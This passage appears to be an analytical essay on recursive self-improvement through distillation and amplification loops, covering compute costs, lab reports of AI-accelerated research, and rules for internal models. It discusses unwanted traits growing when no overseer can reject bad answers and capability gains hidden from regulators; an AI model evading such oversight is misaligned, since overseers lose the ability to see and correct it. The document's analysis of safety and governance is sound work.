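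These were small experiments, with short conversations, little training data and only 12 test questions per trait. They also had no overseer, so H could not reject a bad answer. In the imitation trials nobody chose which answers to pass on, and in the preference trials the newest answer was always preferred. Still, the results partly support the commenter on Cotra's post who thought the imitation version of the loop was safe and the reward version was unsafe. A loop that keeps training its latest model towards whatever H prefers is closer to the case in which traits grew.

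Restarting from the original model in every round is a practical safeguard. Corrêa and colleagues did this in their planning experiments, and their models still improved for several generations. Restarting doesn't help with a flaw that was already in the original model, or with one that the training data keeps reintroducing.

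## How fast the loop could run, what it costs and who could see it

Restarting every round from the original model takes extra training, because each new model has to train again on the examples from earlier rounds. If every round adds one batch of examples, ten rounds without restarts train on ten batches in total. With restarts, the first model trains on one batch, the second on two and so on, for a total of 55 batches. How much this matters depends on how much of the work in a round is training rather than amplification.

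### What ten rounds would take

One unit is the computation a model needs for one direct answer. Suppose an amplified answer takes 100 units, because the system reasons for 100 times as long or makes 100 attempts. A common rule of thumb is that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so training on a final answer of ordinary length takes about 3 units. The table is based on a million training examples per round.

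| | Units of computation |
|---|---|
| Amplifying one question | 100 |
| Training on the result | 3 |
| One round | 103 million |
| One round, if a check rejects three results out of four | 403 million |
| Ten rounds with a network of constant size | 1.03 billion |
| Ten rounds with a network that doubles in size every round | 105 billion |

Nearly all the work is amplification, so restarts add little at first. Over ten rounds, they raise the total from 1.03 billion units to about 1.17 billion. Over a hundred rounds, they would multiply the total by 2.4, because the stock of old examples keeps growing.

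Ord's Forethought essay gives rough figures for a model like GPT-4: a trillion parameters, ten trillion tokens of training text and a thousand tokens per answer. With these figures, *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes about 30 billion units. Ten rounds with a network of constant size would add about 3.4%.

A million examples may be far too few to teach general ability, though. With a billion per round, each round would take as much computation as 3.4 pretraining runs. Harder problems also require more computation per example, because the model needs more attempts to produce one solution.

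A small starting budget can also make early progress look easier to sustain than it is. A developer that uses 0.3% of its computation on a round can use a hundred times as much next year, but it can't repeat that increase without multiplying its total computation. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this kind of reason, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation.

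If distillation kept the whole gain from amplification, the new model would save 99 units of computation on every answer that used to need amplification, and after about a million answers the savings would equal the computation used for the round. Ord notes that companies apparently already use more computation to run their leading models than to train them, so they have a good reason to do the thinking once, during training, instead of every time a customer asks.

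### Ord's list of practical problems

Ord's essay lists five ways the loop could fall short even if the idea is sound: progress could plateau quickly, the networks could grow rapidly, each round could be slow, the loop could need too many rounds, or it could require years of engineering.

As the loop approaches a plateau, each further gain takes more computation. In the block-stacking tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the first generation added 58 solved tasks out of 1,000, while the fourth and fifth together added five. If every generation took the same amount of computation, each extra task in the last two generations took about 23 times as much as in the first.

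The computation added by enlarging the network depends almost entirely on how fast it grows. If the network doubles every round, the tenth round takes 512 times as much computation as the first, and all ten together take about as much as 3.5 pretraining runs. If it grows by 10% a round, ten rounds take only 1.6 times as much as they would at constant size. AlphaGo Zero's network stayed the same size throughout its 40-day run, though that may be why the run ended in a plateau.

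The total time the loop takes is the length of a round multiplied by the number of rounds. AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,160 rounds in 40 days, or roughly one every 50 minutes. The table shows how long other schedules would take.

| Length of one round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,160 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 40 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 22 years |
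| 3.5 months | 2.9 years | 29 years | 338 years |

The last row is for a loop that needs a new pretraining run every time. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. Ord expected rounds to be much shorter than the gaps between major pretraining runs, because the developer can keep training an existing model. The RISE experiments did this for about 250 small rounds.

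More chips shorten a round only up to a point. With enough chips, a hundred separate attempts take no longer than one. But the steps in a single chain of thought have to run one after another, so if a direct answer takes ten seconds, a chain a hundred times as long takes about 17 minutes. A loop that learns from experiments also has to wait for their results. The loop should therefore run fastest in mathematics and coding, where it also has the best judges.

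The need for years of engineering looked like a serious obstacle when Ord wrote in February 2025. Of the obstacles on the list, it has probably weakened the most since then, because AI now does much of the engineering. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. AI help with engineering could make it easier for a company to build the loop, but it is a different kind of self-improvement from the loop itself.

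### Two things called recursive self-improvement

AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes AI systems that help develop their successors. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this AI R&D automation and uses "recursive self-improvement" only when the process needs no human intervention. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for iterated distillation and amplification.

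In Ord's loop, a model works slowly on a problem, and its successor learns to give the result quickly. The training method can stay as people designed it, as it did throughout AlphaGo Zero's run. In automated research, the model changes the method itself. An agent might find a better way to filter training text or a faster way to use the chips, and the next model benefits even if it never learns from any of its predecessor's answers.

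Either could succeed without the other. A company could automate most of its research and find that distillation still loses the value of long reasoning. Another could run the loop for hundreds of rounds with a procedure that no AI helped write. The two could also reinforce each other if research agents worked out how to distil long reasoning without the losses Kaur and colleagues measured.

A company's overall pace is poor evidence about the loop. One could test the loop by comparing successive models at the same short reasoning budget, to see whether each can quickly solve problems that its predecessor could solve only with longer reasoning. Most of the figures that companies publish don't measure this.

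### What the laboratories report

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

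This is evidence about automated research. If METR is right, it also implies that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, made the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more computing power, which hasn't sped up, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, output grows with the square root of labour:

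```
speed of finding better methods = √(labour speed-up)
labour speed-up needed = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times
```

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but the first depends heavily on the assumption about equal importance, and the second depends on people judging how much a tool helps them, which they often do poorly.

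A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong thread, suggests that Anthropic may have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and that AI research assistants may have had little to do with its faster progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If this reading is right, METR's figure is somewhat more relevant to the loop, since this kind of training teaches a model from its own successful reasoning. But the change would be a single jump from adopting a new method, with no sign that each round was speeding up the next. METR's staff saw far more data than nostalgebraist did, so their explanation deserves more weight, though outsiders can't check the evidence behind it.

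Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps to build its successors, so both statements concern automated research. Both may be true,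 because AI can contribute a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, but an index is better evidence of pace than a remark in an interview.

OpenAI's figure is the most dramatic but probably the least informative about the loop. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.156 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 17% more probability.

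Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), which is where the loop would normally run. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026). The loss also hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while training on reasoning made the models far more capable (Don't Worry About the Vase 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A loop could have worked very well during those years without showing up in the pretraining loss.

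The loop could lower pretraining loss if an amplified model wrote high-quality text for the next model to pretrain on, a possibility Ord's essay also considers. In small experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. Better text could therefore plausibly explain part of OpenAI's drop, but no published evidence shows that amplified models wrote it.

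Other explanations are simpler. gw argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Ord suspects a flaw in the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader indices of capability also show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that the explanation is a difference in how well models use additional output tokens.

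### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks that AI already improves AI but won't do so explosively. He says the case for explosive improvement assumes that models keep improving themselves and producing new models, that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that no added friction slows the process. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

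The speed of the loop depends heavily on how much each generation of models shortens the time needed to build the next. Suppose the next generation takes six months. If every generation halved the time needed for the one after it, the times would be 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of generations would fit into one year. If each generation cut the time by only 10%, they would fit into five years. If growing complexity exactly cancelled the help from AI, every generation would take six months, however good the AI research assistants became.

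Lambert expects friction mainly because AI agents are best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's loss on a test set, while good researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that in the stages after pretraining, over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse in other areas. More agents also produce more repetition. Lambert also cites an older argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better.

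*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test that supports the point about research. Researchers gave models the questions behind other people's unpublished submissions to a leading conference. The models could build and run experiments, but they didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they should start over. Salvaggio also notes that METR's assessment relied on tasks with checkable answers, where one would expect the largest gains.

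METR's findings count against the strongest form of Lambert's argument. Eight months after the essay appeared, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But a doubled pace is consistent with either a steeper straight line or the start of an exponential curve, and only a second doubling would clearly favour the exponential.

Lambert's argument is about automated research and applies only partly to the loop. An agent that improves one number at the expense of others is a poor researcher, but a loop with a proof checker only has to improve one number. The argument is much stronger against a loop meant to raise ability in every field at once, because its developers would have to keep many skills from deteriorating over hundreds of rounds.

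### Gains that outsiders can't see

Ord's essay points out that a company could run the loop entirely inside its own data centres and greatly raise the ability of its best model without anyone outside knowing. Lawmakers and the public would then form their views by using the much weaker models that had been released, so lawmakers would probably regulate less and the eventual release would come as a bigger shock.

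Distillation would make that shock worse. If a company has to use 100 times as much computation on each answer to get its results, its chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, so the new ability spreads slowly. A distilled model doesn't need the extra computation, so the company could run it on every available chip on the first day.

Something like Ord's hidden gap already exists, whatever training method produced it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the usual pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI made its research less than twice as fast. In a confidential version, it was less certain and considered a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice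 as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had let it read both.

Even METR's account has large gaps, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A working recipe for the loop would be that kind of information, so the lack of one in public reports is almost no evidence that none exists.

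Ord recommended requiring companies to disclose what their best models can do now and what they plan to build next. A company could do this without revealing its training methods, for example by reporting what share of a hard test an internal model solves.

### Rules for models that stay inside a company

When Ord wrote, the EU's AI Act placed extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Running the loop would count towards that threshold, because the Act includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. But Ord read the Act as triggering oversight only once the company deploys the model.

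The Act's text, as adopted in 2024, largely supports that reading. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which could give regulators some warning if the company intends to release it. If a company uses an internal model to train one that it releases, one could argue that the internal model is essential to the product, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

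California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) goes further. Its strictest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so officials may learn of a dangerous internal model long before the public does.

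GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify their claims. But a risk summary doesn't have to include how quickly ability is rising, and a company that underestimates the risk will send a reassuring summary. A May review by METR (2026) is a partial precedent. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its February models automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but found that the evidence in the company's report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

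New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. The limits would cover internal models as well as released ones. But Anthropic warned in its response that companies would then have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. A loop that runs after pretraining could take a model from GPT-4o's level to o3's, and perhaps much further, without changing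 the pretraining loss.
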